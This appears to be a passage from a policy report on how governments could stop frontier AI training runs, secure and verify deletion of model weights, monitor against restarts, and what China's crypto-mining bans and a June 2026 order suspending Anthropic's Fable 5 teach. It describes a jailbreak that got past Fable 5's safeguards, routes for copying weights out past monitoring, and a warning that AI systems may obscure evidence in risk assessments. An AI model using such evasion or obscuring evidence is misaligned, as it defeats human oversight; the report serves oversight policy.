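| Checkpoint storage at each campus | The latest few checkpoints and some older ones | The developer, and the cloud provider at its own campus |
| Replicas and backups | Copies that storage software makes automatically, sometimes in another region | Whoever operates the storage |
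| Memory of accelerators and servers | The current state of the run | Nobody needs to, because it vanishes without power |
| Research clusters | Weights for testing, and compressed or specialized versions | The developer |
| Servers for customers | Finished models | The developer |
| Cloud partners' own services | Finished models that the partner sells | The partner |
| Government systems | Finished models for official use, such as the one OpenAI agreed in 2025 to install at Los Alamos National Laboratory | The agency |
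| Staff computers and portable drives | Nothing, if staff follow the rules | The person who has the device |

The unfinished model in the test case would normally exist only in storage, in memory and on research clusters. The previous model, which the internal agents use, could be in almost any of the locations listed in the table.

Copying a checkpoint requires reading the file, so a log of all reads since the run began would give officials a list of machines to check. The log may have gaps, because high-speed storage attached to a training cluster often handles too many reads to record each one.

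Taking custody of the weights also leaves the developer with its knowledge of how to build the model. RAND points out that a company can centralize weights on secured servers, but the insights behind a model are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and can leak in conversation.

### Minutes to copy

An ordinary 10-gigabit line can carry a terabyte in about 13 minutes, so the weights could be in another country soon after the order is served. In the 24 hours that the order allows, the same line could carry 108 TB, or nine full checkpoints of 12 TB. An order should therefore allow time for halting the run but ban copying, moving or deleting checkpoints as soon as it is served. Officials should also contact the cloud provider slightly before the developer, so that the provider can freeze the storage at its campus. Nobody outside the developer can do that at the leased campus,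 so the ban there depends on the threat of punishment until officers arrive.

A cap on outgoing traffic would slow copying from the leased campus while still letting engineers send the commands to pause the run. At 3 megabits a second, a terabyte would take about a month to copy out. Anthropic adopted limits on outgoing traffic in May 2025 to make theft harder. Barnett cites research on compressing weights for theft, and tenfold compression would shorten the month to three days. A cap also wouldn't stop someone from carrying the data out on a portable drive.

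### Sealing, moving, locking and deleting

Officials can secure a checkpoint in four basic ways. No frontier developer is publicly known to have been through any of them under a government order, so this comparison is based on how storage systems generally work.

| Method | What happens | Time needed | Main weakness | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seal in place | The operator blocks all accounts and switches the storage off, and officials put seals on the racks | Hours | People at the site can break the seals | Yes |
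| Move to a custodian | An outside body takes the drives or a copy | About 13 hours to write 12 TB to one drive, less with several | A copy is one more thing to guard, and the original remains | Yes |
| Destroy the encryption keys | The data stays on the drives but nobody can read it | Seconds, or weeks if the system imposes a delay | Unencrypted copies, and copies under other keys, survive | No |
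| Delete | Software erases the files and overwrites the space | Hours to days | Forgotten replicas and backups survive | No |

A seal shows that someone has opened a rack but does not keep them out. In December 2002 North Korea removed the seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency had placed at its Yongbyon nuclear site and obstructed the agency's cameras. The agency knew almost at once but had no way to stop it, whereas an American court could at least send marshals.

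A custodian has to be at least as secure as the developer, and no such custodian exists for frontier weights. A national laboratory is the most obvious candidate. It could confirm that it had received an exact copy by comparing hashes, short fingerprints that change if any part of a file changes. Matching hashes would not show that the developer had handed over the right file. To check that, someone would have to load the model, measure its error on some of the training data and compare the result with the run's log.

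Encryption is the quickest means of control. A storage system typically encrypts each file with its own key, then encrypts those keys with a master key kept inside a tamper-resistant device. If the operator destroys the master key, every file that depends on it becomes unreadable, including forgotten backups. The US standards institute NIST accepts this as a way to erase storage. However, the weights must be decrypted to run on accelerators, so unencrypted copies exist wherever the model has been running, and an engineer may have exported some.

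The operator can also disable a key without destroying it. Amazon's key service makes customers wait at least seven days before a deletion takes effect, and the key does not work in the meantime. For a longer hold, a key can be split into shares with a method Adi Shamir published in 1979. If the developer, a court and a custodian each held one share, and opening the files took any two, neither the developer nor an agency could use the model alone. In the test case, officials would probably do best to seal the storage at both campuses and split the keys, which keeps every later choice open.

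### Can anyone prove that a model is gone?

Barnett argues that nobody yet knows how to verify that a trained model has been deleted. Ordinary training puts copies on many chips and saves checkpoints throughout, and weights are as easy to copy as any other file. Even tamper-proof logs would not prove deletion, because someone might extract the weights through a side channel, for example by measuring a chip's power use while it computes. The developer could do this more easily than any outsider. A state that had deleted a model might therefore be unable to convince its rivals that it had done so.

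The central claim holds because no inspection can show that a copy does not exist somewhere, but parts of the argument are weaker than they look. Most of the copies that training creates are in memory and vanish when the machines lose power, so officials need to worry only about those that reached a drive. The side-channel study that Barnett cites dealt with small networks on a microcontroller, a very different setting from a trillion weights spread over many chips. However, engineers who can read the files don't need a side channel.

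Laboratories had the same problem accounting for smallpox samples. After the disease was eradicated, they were supposed to destroy theirs or send them to one of two official stores. In 2014, staff clearing a storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus in Maryland found overlooked vials of the virus from the 1950s.

A government dealing with a domestic company can do more than Barnett's rival states, because it can take testimony under oath, search premises and punish a false statement years later. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete the face recognition models it had built with users' pictures and to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. But written assurances can be false. Facebook accepted certifications that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had destroyed Facebook users' data, and in March 2018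 journalists reported that copies still existed.

How much a domestic government needs to know depends on what it fears. Sworn statements and spot checks may be enough if it fears further training, because a hidden checkpoint is of limited use without thousands of accelerators running for months, and a few companies own most of those. The same checks leave a serious gap if it fears that someone will use the model, because one server is enough for that. For a model that dangerous, Barnett recommends at least monitoring the developer's inference and watching for weights leaving its systems, but warns that copies could have left before monitoring began.

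### How well developers guard their weights

A checkpoint in storage is also worth stealing. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), set out the usual scale for protection against theft. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security company whose chief executive was one of the co-authors, counts 38 distinct ways of attacking weights. The scale has five security levels (SL), according to the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

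| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable agencies |

Developers publish little about their security levels. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. A 2026 newsletter article, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts them at roughly SL3. It also describes a reported breach in April 2026, when an unauthorized group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. The group could use the model, which is different from having its weights, but SL3 is supposed to deal with insiders. Both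 estimates come from outsiders, and no published audit confirms them.

SL5 is further off. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a standard for AI data centers, in May. Barnett and colleagues rated model weight security as medium in readiness.

Better security can help officials enforce a stop order, because a company that keeps its weights on a few closely watched systems, and lets few people read them, can tell officials where the copies are. But the security levels mostly measure protection against thieves, and after a stop order the person most likely to copy a checkpoint may have the developer's permission. Anthropic's safety policy comes closer to addressing this problem. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that the policy now requires protection against insiders and recommends that the whole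 industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

A hold could also increase the risk of theft. The developer might move its best security staff to other work, and foreign intelligence services would learn from a public order that a valuable model was in storage. A determined state could probably steal a model protected at SL3, and a foreign developer would then continue the run that the American developer had been ordered to stop.

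### Destroying or preserving the model

Among the proposals that Perez examined, only House bill H.R. 9917 would require a company to preserve the weights and telemetry when it receives an order. Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act would bar the government from ordering a model's destruction.

The company's right to appeal is a strong reason to preserve the checkpoints. Under H.R. 9917, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. If the checkpoints were gone by then, a company that won could recover nothing except perhaps money. By day 48, the test-case run has used about $230 million of computing at the assumed price. Investigators also need the model, because if it behaved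 dangerously, they can find out how and why only by running it again. Researchers could also use it to test whether new safeguards would have caught the behavior.

But someone has to guard a preserved model for as long as it exists, and a later administration could hand it back. If the weights would let a small group cause mass deaths, keeping them as evidence might not be worth the risk.

Destroying the weights has limited value because the developer still knows how to train the model. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Repeating the $230 million run a year later would then cost about $77 million at the slowest of these rates and less than $4 million at the fastest. This also limits the value of any hold on a single checkpoint. Barnett thinks governments would also need some restrictions on research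 to restrain AI progress for more than a few months.

Officials could keep one complete, encrypted set of checkpoints and weights in custody, split its decryption key into shares, and have the developer delete all other copies. There would be fewer places to steal the model from, and a court could still order its return. If an official believes a model is so dangerous that even one guarded copy is unacceptable, the official should have to persuade a judge before anyone destroys that copy.

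### Watching for a restart

H.R. 9917 would make the Secretary check that a company had complied, but it does not say for how long. The available methods differ in what they miss and how well they last:

| Method | What it would reveal | What it would miss | How long it could last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors | Machines switched on, hardware moved | Work at other sites | Years, if the staff rotate |
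| Power readings | A large restart at an idle campus | A few servers, or any change at a campus busy with other work | Indefinitely, at little cost |
| Storage and key logs | Attempts to open a checkpoint | Copies outside the logged systems | Indefinitely, if an outsider keeps the logs |
| Seals and cameras | Someone opening a rack or removing a drive | Remote use of equipment left connected | Years, with regular visits |
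| Staff testimony | Hidden copies, restarts elsewhere | Whatever the witnesses do not know or will not say | Less useful as people leave |

Power readings can catch a resumed training run if the accelerators at a campus are switched off. If a meter can detect a change of 1 MW, the developer could secretly run only about 700 accelerators, which would need nearly five years to finish the last fifth of the test-case run. But 700 would be plenty to run the model. If the accelerators are left idling, each campus still draws about 17 MW and the cooling load changes with the weather, so a much larger restart could go unnoticed.

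Once the checkpoints are sealed and encrypted, nobody has a legitimate reason to use the key, so even one use in the log is a warning. The log has to go to someone outside the company as it is written, because otherwise the developer, or an agent with access to its systems, could edit it.

Barnett suggests modeling inspections on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations its own staff at each operating nuclear plant. Barnett and colleagues also propose audit teams inside developers, like the compliance monitors that banks have had to accept, and rate these as medium in readiness. One such monitor stayed at HSBC for more than four years after the bank's 2012 settlement over money laundering. They rate automated auditors, meaning AI systems that watch AI development, as low in readiness.

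Staff may be the best source on whether a copy went somewhere else, which instruments cannot detect. Restarting a frontier run takes a team of engineers, any of whom might talk, although one person can copy a file. H.R. 9917 would let the Secretary issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath. Perez notes that California and Connecticut already forbid frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report dangers. The protection covers only staff responsible for safety who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who saw a sealed run restart might lack a safety role or be unable to show such a danger. A stop order or the law behind it should protect anyone who reports a breach.

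Under H.R. 9917, a violation caused by a technical defect would not count if the company corrected the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A model that came back into use through a supposed software error could therefore run for weeks without a penalty.

Perez discusses a design that would make checking easier, in which accelerators work only while they have a license that someone must renew periodically. The stop would then continue by default, and officials would not need to catch a restart because the developer would need permission for one. Barnett and colleagues give hardware controls of this general kind a low rating, and accelerators already installed in data centers do not have them.

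### Conditions for starting again

Perez found no instrument in force that specifies who may authorize a stopped system's return to service, or on what evidence. H.R. 9917 would not change this, since its orders would have no time limit and no conditions for lifting them. The FRONTIER Act would require both. Perez proposes that every order state the conditions for resumption and who may certify that the company has met them, and that each order expire after a short period unless the agency shows again that the order is necessary. The June order against Anthropic ended roughly this way, although no statute required it. The company fixed the defect, the government validated the fix, and access returned in stages.

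An expiry date on a hold protects the developer from an agency that forgets about the hold or prefers never to decide. But the hold can then lapse because officials were busy or a new administration lost interest, even though the danger is unchanged. If the hold has conditions but no expiry date, the agency can prolong it by repeatedly finding the evidence insufficient. Using both conditions and an expiry date seems right, with frequent renewals at first and less frequent ones later.

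Aviation offers a precedent for setting specific conditions for lifting a stop. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes and lifted the order 20 months later. It required new flight control software, wiring changes, new pilot training and a test flight of each stored aircraft before it carried passengers. The agency could list these requirements because it knew by then what had caused the crashes. Officials who stop a training run because of what the model might do may not know what needs fixing, so their first condition would have to be an investigation to identify it.

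Outside evaluators would need to run the model by loading the last checkpoint on an isolated server, so a hold has to allow supervised use, and the custodian of the key has to be willing to open the files. Perez also points to a warning in Anthropic's own policy that AI systems may do much of the analysis behind future risk assessments and may be able to obscure evidence. Anthropic says such analyses should meet very high evidentiary standards, which Perez considers a poor response to a system that can tamper with the evidence. Whoever certifies that a run may resume should therefore be able to do so without relying on the developer's models. The order should also specify who pays for custody and what happens to the sealed checkpoints if the developer gives up or goes bankrupt before it meets the conditions.

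## What cryptocurrency mining crackdowns show

Several governments have already tried to shut down the cryptocurrency mining industry's computers and keep them off. Miners run specialized machines that use large amounts of electricity to guess the answers to numerical puzzles, and they earn new coins, usually bitcoin, for correct guesses.

The usual measure of mining is the hash rate, the number of guesses per second that miners make at the network's puzzles. The bitcoin network's hash rate is now close to 1,000 exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is 10¹⁸ guesses. Anyone can estimate the total from how quickly miners solve the puzzles, so outsiders can see a large shutdown within days. Finding out where the remaining machines are is much harder.

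### China's orders in 2021

China's share of the world's bitcoin mining fell from 75.5 percent in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021, according to *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021). The estimates come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which uses location data from mining pools, services that combine the guesses of many miners and divide the rewards among them.

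On 21 May 2021, at a meeting of a State Council committee on financial stability, China's central government decided to crack down on bitcoin mining and trading. The official summary, the State Council's *Vice-premier calls on preventing financial risks* (2021), deals mostly with finance and mentions this in one clause. It sets no deadline and gives no agency the job, which left the provinces to work out the rest.

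Inner Mongolia acted before the central decision, with a notice on 9 March that gave existing mines until April to close, according to China Daily's *Inner Mongolia to shut down cryptocurrency mining projects in April* (2021). Four days after the committee met, the region proposed eight more measures, translated in The Block's *China's Inner Mongolia set to impose eight measures on crypto mining ban*. These targeted the miners' suppliers as much as the miners. They would penalize data centers and power stations that hid mines, and revoke the licenses of telecoms companies involved in mining.

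Xinjiang gave the shortest notice. On 9 June, a prefecture told officials in the Zhundong industrial park, a mining center surrounded by coal plants, to stop all mining by 2 p.m. that day (The Block, *Some bitcoin miners in Xinjiang ordered to shut down after China's crackdown*, 2021). By that evening, four large Chinese pools had lost between 11 and 30 percent of their hash rate in 24 hours, while the two main foreign pools held steady (The Block, *Chinese bitcoin mining pools experience sharp hash rate drop*, 2021).

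Sichuan's order of 18 June is the clearest example of how officials used the power companies. CoinDesk's *Sichuan becomes latest Chinese province to order bitcoin miner shutdown* includes a full translation. State Grid, the state-owned utility, had identified 26 companies as probable miners, and local governments had two days to close them with the utility's help. Every power company also had to check its customers, cut off any mine it found and report by 25 June. The provincial planning agency would monitor electricity use and report daily. Chinese media reported that power to all mines in the province stopped at midnight on 20 June (Hong Kong Free Press' *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining* (2021)).

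The network's hash rate fell from an average of about 150 EH/s in early June to a low of 57 EH/s on 27 June, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) gives a smaller fall of 38 percent for June, probably because it covers a longer period and a single day's figure is noisy. Even so, miners outside China had contributed roughly 80 EH/s in April, more than the whole network did at its low. Almost all of China's large mines must have stopped by 27 June, about five weeks after the committee met and less than three weeks after the first same-day order.

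In September a national notice from the central government banned new mines and barred power generators from supplying miners. It also made the ban on new projects a criterion for judging local governments' energy savings, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). This addressed a weakness, because some provinces had welcomed miners for the jobs they created and the electricity they bought. In November the authorities expelled a former Jiangxi official for offenses that included supporting mining, as Bloomberg's *China warns state firms on crypto mining, mulls punitive steps* (2021) reported.

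### The return of covert mining

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's estimate of China's share of global Bitcoin mining fell from 34.3 percent in June 2021 to zero in July and August, then jumped to 22.3 percent in September (CoinDesk's *China Can’t Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022)). In January 2022 it was 21.1 percent. The centre doubted that miners could have found or built hidden sites for 30 EH/s of computing power within a month. It thought many had restarted earlier while hiding behind foreign internet addresses, then became confident enough to use Chinese ones. In August, Ireland and Germany together appeared to host 9 percent of the world's mining, although the centre knew of little or no mining there.

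China's reported hashrate of zero was probably false, at least by August 2021. China stopped nearly all mining in June, but mining resumed within three months. By January 2022 the country's hashrate was about 40 EH/s, compared with about 70 EH/s in April 2021.

Covert Bitcoin mining has continued in China despite the 2021 ban. Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025) summarizes a November 2025 Reuters report that ranked China third in the world, with 14 percent of global mining, helped by cheap electricity and surplus data center capacity. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, 12.2 percent in mid-2026, or about 115 EH/s (115 million trillion guesses per second). Its publisher, Luxor, sells services to miners, and any estimate of a hidden activity is rough. If the machines use 20 joules per trillion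 guesses, as recent models do, they draw about 2.3 GW, 16 times as much as the training run in the test case. Older machines would draw more.

A dispute over a later crackdown shows how hard it is for outsiders to measure the effect of a shutdown. In December 2025 the head of a chip company claimed that closures in Xinjiang had shut down at least 400,000 machines and cut the network's hashrate by about 100 EH/s. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) used data from mining pools to estimate the cut at about 20 EH/s. The smaller figure fits later estimates better. Luxor's figure for China fell by 30 EH/s between late 2025 and mid-2026. If China had shrunk at the same rate as the rest of the network, it would have lost about 12 EH/s, which leaves about 18 EH/s that the wider decline doesn't explain.

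### How officials found the mines

Bloomberg's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms* (2021) explains that investigators could trace a miner's connection to a mining pool back to an internet address, and from there to an account with an electric company. In October 2021, Jiangsu province found about 4,500 addresses linked to illegal mining, about a fifth of them at public institutions. Together, the addresses used 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 2.4 kW each, or about one mining machine per address. The total was less than a sixth of what one campus in the test case uses.

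Officials also looked for unusual electricity use. Inner Mongolia set up a platform where the public could report mines, according to Caixin Global's *Walls Close In on Cryptocurrency Miners in Inner Mongolia* (2021). In 2022 Shanghai told data center operators to check their own sites and sign a no-mining pledge. Operators who broke it faced higher electricity prices and a mark on their credit record (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, *关于签署不参与虚拟货币“挖矿”行为信用承诺书的通知*, 2022).

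Mines off the public grid were harder to find. The Block's *Chinese bitcoin mining pools see further hash rate plunge* (2021) reported that many smaller mines in Sichuan bought electricity directly from private hydropower plants, so State Grid did not know about them. Yunnan ordered a crackdown on such deals. According to Fortune (2021), cryptocurrency news sites had first reported that Yunnan was banning mining outright, then withdrew the story because the notice appeared to be fake. An order to stop an AI training run could also be forged, so a data center operator told to act within hours would need a quick way to confirm it was genuine.

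### Shorter cases

Kazakhstan took in many of the miners who left China, and its share of global hashrate reached 18.1 percent in August 2021. Power shortages followed. In January 2022, a week-long internet shutdown during political unrest forced miners to stop, and later that month the national grid operator cut off electricity to mining farms for about a week. The government raised taxes on mining and pursued unregistered miners but never banned the industry. By mid-2026 Kazakhstan had about 15 EH/s, or 1.6 percent of the total, according to Philpot. That is a proportionally steeper decline than China's under a ban, although high costs and better prospects elsewhere probably contributed.

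Iran licenses miners and suspends them when electricity is short. In May 2021 it banned all mining until late September, but Cambridge still recorded 3.75 EH/s there in August. President Hassan Rouhani had said that about 85 percent of the country's mining was unlicensed, so the ban mostly affected the licensed minority.

Kosovo banned mining in early January 2022 during an energy crisis, and police seized hundreds of machines within days. Officers can carry a mining machine out of a house, which they can't do with a rack of 72 accelerators.

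In April 2025, Kuwait raided houses used for cryptocurrency mining in the Wafra area, and its electricity ministry reported that electricity consumption there fell by 55 percent within a week. Some of the houses had used many times as much power as an ordinary home.

Venezuela reaffirmed its ban in May 2026, yet Philpot estimates that the country's hash rate rose by a fifth. He quotes an analyst who says the state does most of the mining. A stop order could have a similar exception if the government kept using a model it had made the developer withdraw.

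The speed of these measures varied widely:

| Measure | Notice given | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia, March 2021 | About seven weeks | Miners began leaving the region at once |
| Zhundong park, Xinjiang, June 2021 | Hours | Large pools lost up to 30 percent within a day |
| Sichuan, June 2021 | Two days | Power reportedly stopped across the province on the deadline |
| Iran, May 2021 | Almost none | Unlicensed miners continued |
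| Kazakhstan, January 2022 | Days | The grid operator cut supply until the end of the month |
| Kuwait, April 2025 | None | Local electricity use fell by more than half in a week |

Long notice gave miners time to move their machines, and it could give a developer time to move a training run or copy its checkpoints. A stop order would therefore be closer to the short Zhundong notice than to the longer Inner Mongolian one.

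### Mining and training compared

Mining guesses are independent, so a machine can work alone in a cupboard. At 2.4 kW per address, the training run in the test case would need about 58,000 addresses, with fewer than two accelerators at each. Ordinary internet connections could not carry the data that the accelerators have to exchange. Some methods spread training across fewer, larger clusters, but no known method would let a developer hide a frontier run the way miners hide their machines.

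| | Mining | The training run in the test case | A finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest useful unit | One machine, about 3 kW | Tens of thousands of linked accelerators | One server, about 11 kW |
| Outside connection | Slow but constant | None needed within one campus | None needed to run the model |
| What a sudden stop destroys | Nothing except income | Minutes of work | Unfinished tasks |
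| How the work moves | By truck | By copying a checkpoint to another large cluster | By copying the weights to another server |

China's cryptocurrency mines were most like AI training campuses at the start of the crackdown, when many were large industrial sites known to the power company. Officials stopped those sites within days, which suggests that a government can quickly halt a few known campuses if the companies that run them cooperate. Mines rarely have backup power because an outage costs them only income, so they shut down when State Grid cut the supply. An AI campus would be harder to stop this way if it had batteries, generators or its own turbines.

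Kazakhstan's internet shutdown stopped miners because they need a connection to their mining pool to receive work and get paid, but a training run on a single campus could continue without any outside connection.

Miners were also used to moving their machines. In 2020, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9 to 61.1 percent during the rainy season, when hydropower was cheap, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1 to 9.6 percent. After the ban, miners moved many machines abroad. The American share of the global hash rate rose from 16.8 percent in April 2021 to 35.4 percent in August, and by late December the network had nearly regained its former hash rate. A halted AI developer would have to move only a checkpoint, but it would need another cluster with spare capacity.

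Former mines may supply some of that capacity. According to Philpot, publicly traded mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and similar computing, often using the land and power connections that served their mines. A list of large mines would therefore give officials a partial list of places where a stopped run might restart.

Raising electricity prices would be much less effective against AI training than against mining. During its crackdown, Sichuan added a surcharge of 2 yuan (about 30 cents) per kilowatt-hour for mines that had not yet closed. A recent mining machine earns about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour at mid-2026 prices, so it would run at a loss under that surcharge. An accelerator that rents for $2 an hour and draws 1.4 kW brings in about $1.43 per kilowatt-hour. The surcharge would add only about a fifth to the cost of using it, which a developer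 that wanted to finish a frontier run would pay.

The pressure on suppliers would probably transfer better to AI training. Chinese courts now refuse to enforce mining contracts, so a miner whose host fails to keep the machines running usually cannot recover the lost income. If American law made any contract to host a run the government had stopped unenforceable, a cloud provider could not sue for unpaid fees, so it would have a reason to ask what a new customer planned to do with 50,000 accelerators.

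Competition weakens bans on both cryptocurrency mining and AI training. Bitcoin pays out about the same number of coins however many machines are running, so miners who kept going in the summer of 2021 soon earned more because others had stopped. If a government ordered every frontier run to stop at once, a developer who secretly continued would also gain from its rivals' compliance.

### Hiding a finished model

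Covert mining is a better guide to what might happen after a government bans the use of a finished model, because such a model can run on just one or a few servers. The earlier rough estimate was that 30,000 agents would need 3.4 MW. China's hidden miners probably draw several hundred times as much, even though the government has controlled most of the country's power supply and policed the internet throughout the ban.

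However, the comparison with mining overstates how easily someone could hide a model. A mining machine costs a few thousand dollars and can only mine, and manufacturers have sold millions of them. An eight-accelerator server costs several hundred thousand dollars and comes from a handful of suppliers. Miners also had a simple motive, because every machine earned money from its first day, while a hidden model earns nothing unless its owner can use or sell the results without attracting attention.

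China could also accept partial success, since removing half of the mining would have served its stated aims of financial stability and lower energy use. A government worried about a dangerous model could not, because if one copy could help someone cause mass deaths, a ban that stopped nine copies out of ten would leave the danger in place.

The methods that found miners would find few hidden models. A copy of a model running on a private server does not have to connect to anything like a mining pool, so investigators would have no list of addresses to start from. Unusual electricity use might expose an 11 kW server in a house, as it exposed the miners in Kuwait, but not one in an office building or a data center full of similar machines. The public institutions in Jiangsu are a more worrying precedent, because miners at hundreds of addresses there were using power that someone else paid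 for, and meter readings alone had not revealed them.

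## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026 the US government wanted two AI models withdrawn, and one company, Anthropic, could switch off both. This was a simpler task than that of China's officials, who had to find thousands of mines whose owners were hiding them.

### Two versions of one model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and the company offered it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. Fable 5 was for general use. Classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen each exchange, stopped it from answering requests that looked useful for a cyberattack. Perez notes that the classifiers passed such requests, and those about biology and chemistry,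 to a weaker model.

Officials were already considering export controls before the release. Some weeks earlier, they had approved a list of 111 organizations to receive an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) takes this from a Washington Post report, which also said the administration suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration threatened Anthropic with export controls over a case of this kind. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had cut off the customer without any such threat. The earlier dispute may explain why the Commerce Department could produce an order within a day of hearing about a flaw in Fable 5.

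### Friday 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its models, found the flaw, a "jailbreak" that got around the safeguards, and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

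That report and Anthropic's own statement give the following times for Friday, all Eastern:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early in the day | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its latest model |
| 1 p.m. | A government caller gives the company 90 minutes to take down both models |
| 2:30 p.m. | The deadline passes and the models stay up |
| 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
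| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |

The first two entries come from an administration official, who described the hours of persuasion, and a source at Anthropic, who described the 1 p.m. call and said the caller gave no details of the threat. Digital Today, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came to the phone after about an hour and a quarter.

Anthropic shut down the models a little over four and a half hours after the letter. Some accounts say the company complied within 90 minutes, but that was the deadline given in the phone call, and Anthropic let it pass. R Street Institute says only that both models were off by midnight, which would allow up to six and a half hours.

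The informal demand failed, but the formal one worked the same day. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Herrera and Nolan. That evening, Amodei told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the company could not keep the model available under these terms, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." The Wall Street Journal reported the exchange, which thezvi quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

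### A license requirement used as a stop order

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a license before exporting the models or giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees. Export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The letter did not tell Anthropic to take the models offline, but the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

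BIS used an "is informed" letter, its way of notifying one company that it now needs a license for a particular transaction. Lawfare notes that such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that a new rule requires. BIS had previously sent one to Nvidia about chips for China but never used one to restrict access to an AI model.

The legal basis was doubtful. Users of a hosted model send a prompt and receive an answer without seeing the weights, and BIS had earlier classified cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore argues that calling such access a release of technology is a considerable stretch. Giving an employee the weights would probably count as a release. The essay adds that the regulation cited in the letter covers military-intelligence uses linked to certain countries, whereas the letter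 applied worldwide.

These doubts made no difference that night. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, and the controls ended a week later.

### The case for the order and the case against it

Lutnick wrote in the letter that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters. Albergotti (2026) reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had already obtained Mythos, in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. thezvi cites later reporting by The Verge that Albergotti's report confused the June order with the earlier telecoms case.

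Officials mostly gave reporters the jailbreak as the reason for the order. They complained that Anthropic had known a bypass was possible, released the model anyway and then refused to treat Amazon's finding as a real problem. One told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, which might take a few weeks (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)).

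The government's best argument rests on Anthropic's own judgment that the model was too dangerous to release without safeguards. Only those safeguards kept the public from using the model's full abilities. If someone got past them once, officials could reasonably want the model offline while they found out how far the weakness went, even if the first demonstration was harmless.

Anthropic answered that the demonstration showed no such weakness. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that publicly available models could find the same flaws. The company also objected to the process, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent procedure set out in a statute and based on technical facts. It argued that applying the same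 standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases.

The most detailed outside account of the bypass comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. Anthropic had given her Amazon's report. She said the researchers asked several models to review open-source code with known flaws, and new code with flaws they had planted, for security problems. Fable 5 refused, but it fixed the code when they asked it to. The researchers then turned the results into scripts that tested the repairs, which took several manual steps. She thought this was ordinary defensive work that should never have led to export controls.

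Amazon's report included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including some of its own older ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could reproduce it. Anthropic's first statement had mentioned only the finding of minor, known vulnerabilities, so the exploit slightly strengthened the government's case.

On this evidence, Anthropic had the better case about the demonstration. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and Moussouris read the report because the company showed it to her. The evidence also doesn't measure what a skilled attacker could have done with the technique. thezvi proposed testing this directly by having people use the technique to attack real, unpatched software that Mythos could exploit and weaker models could not. If Fable 5 gave them no more help than the weaker models, the government's worry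 would have been misplaced.

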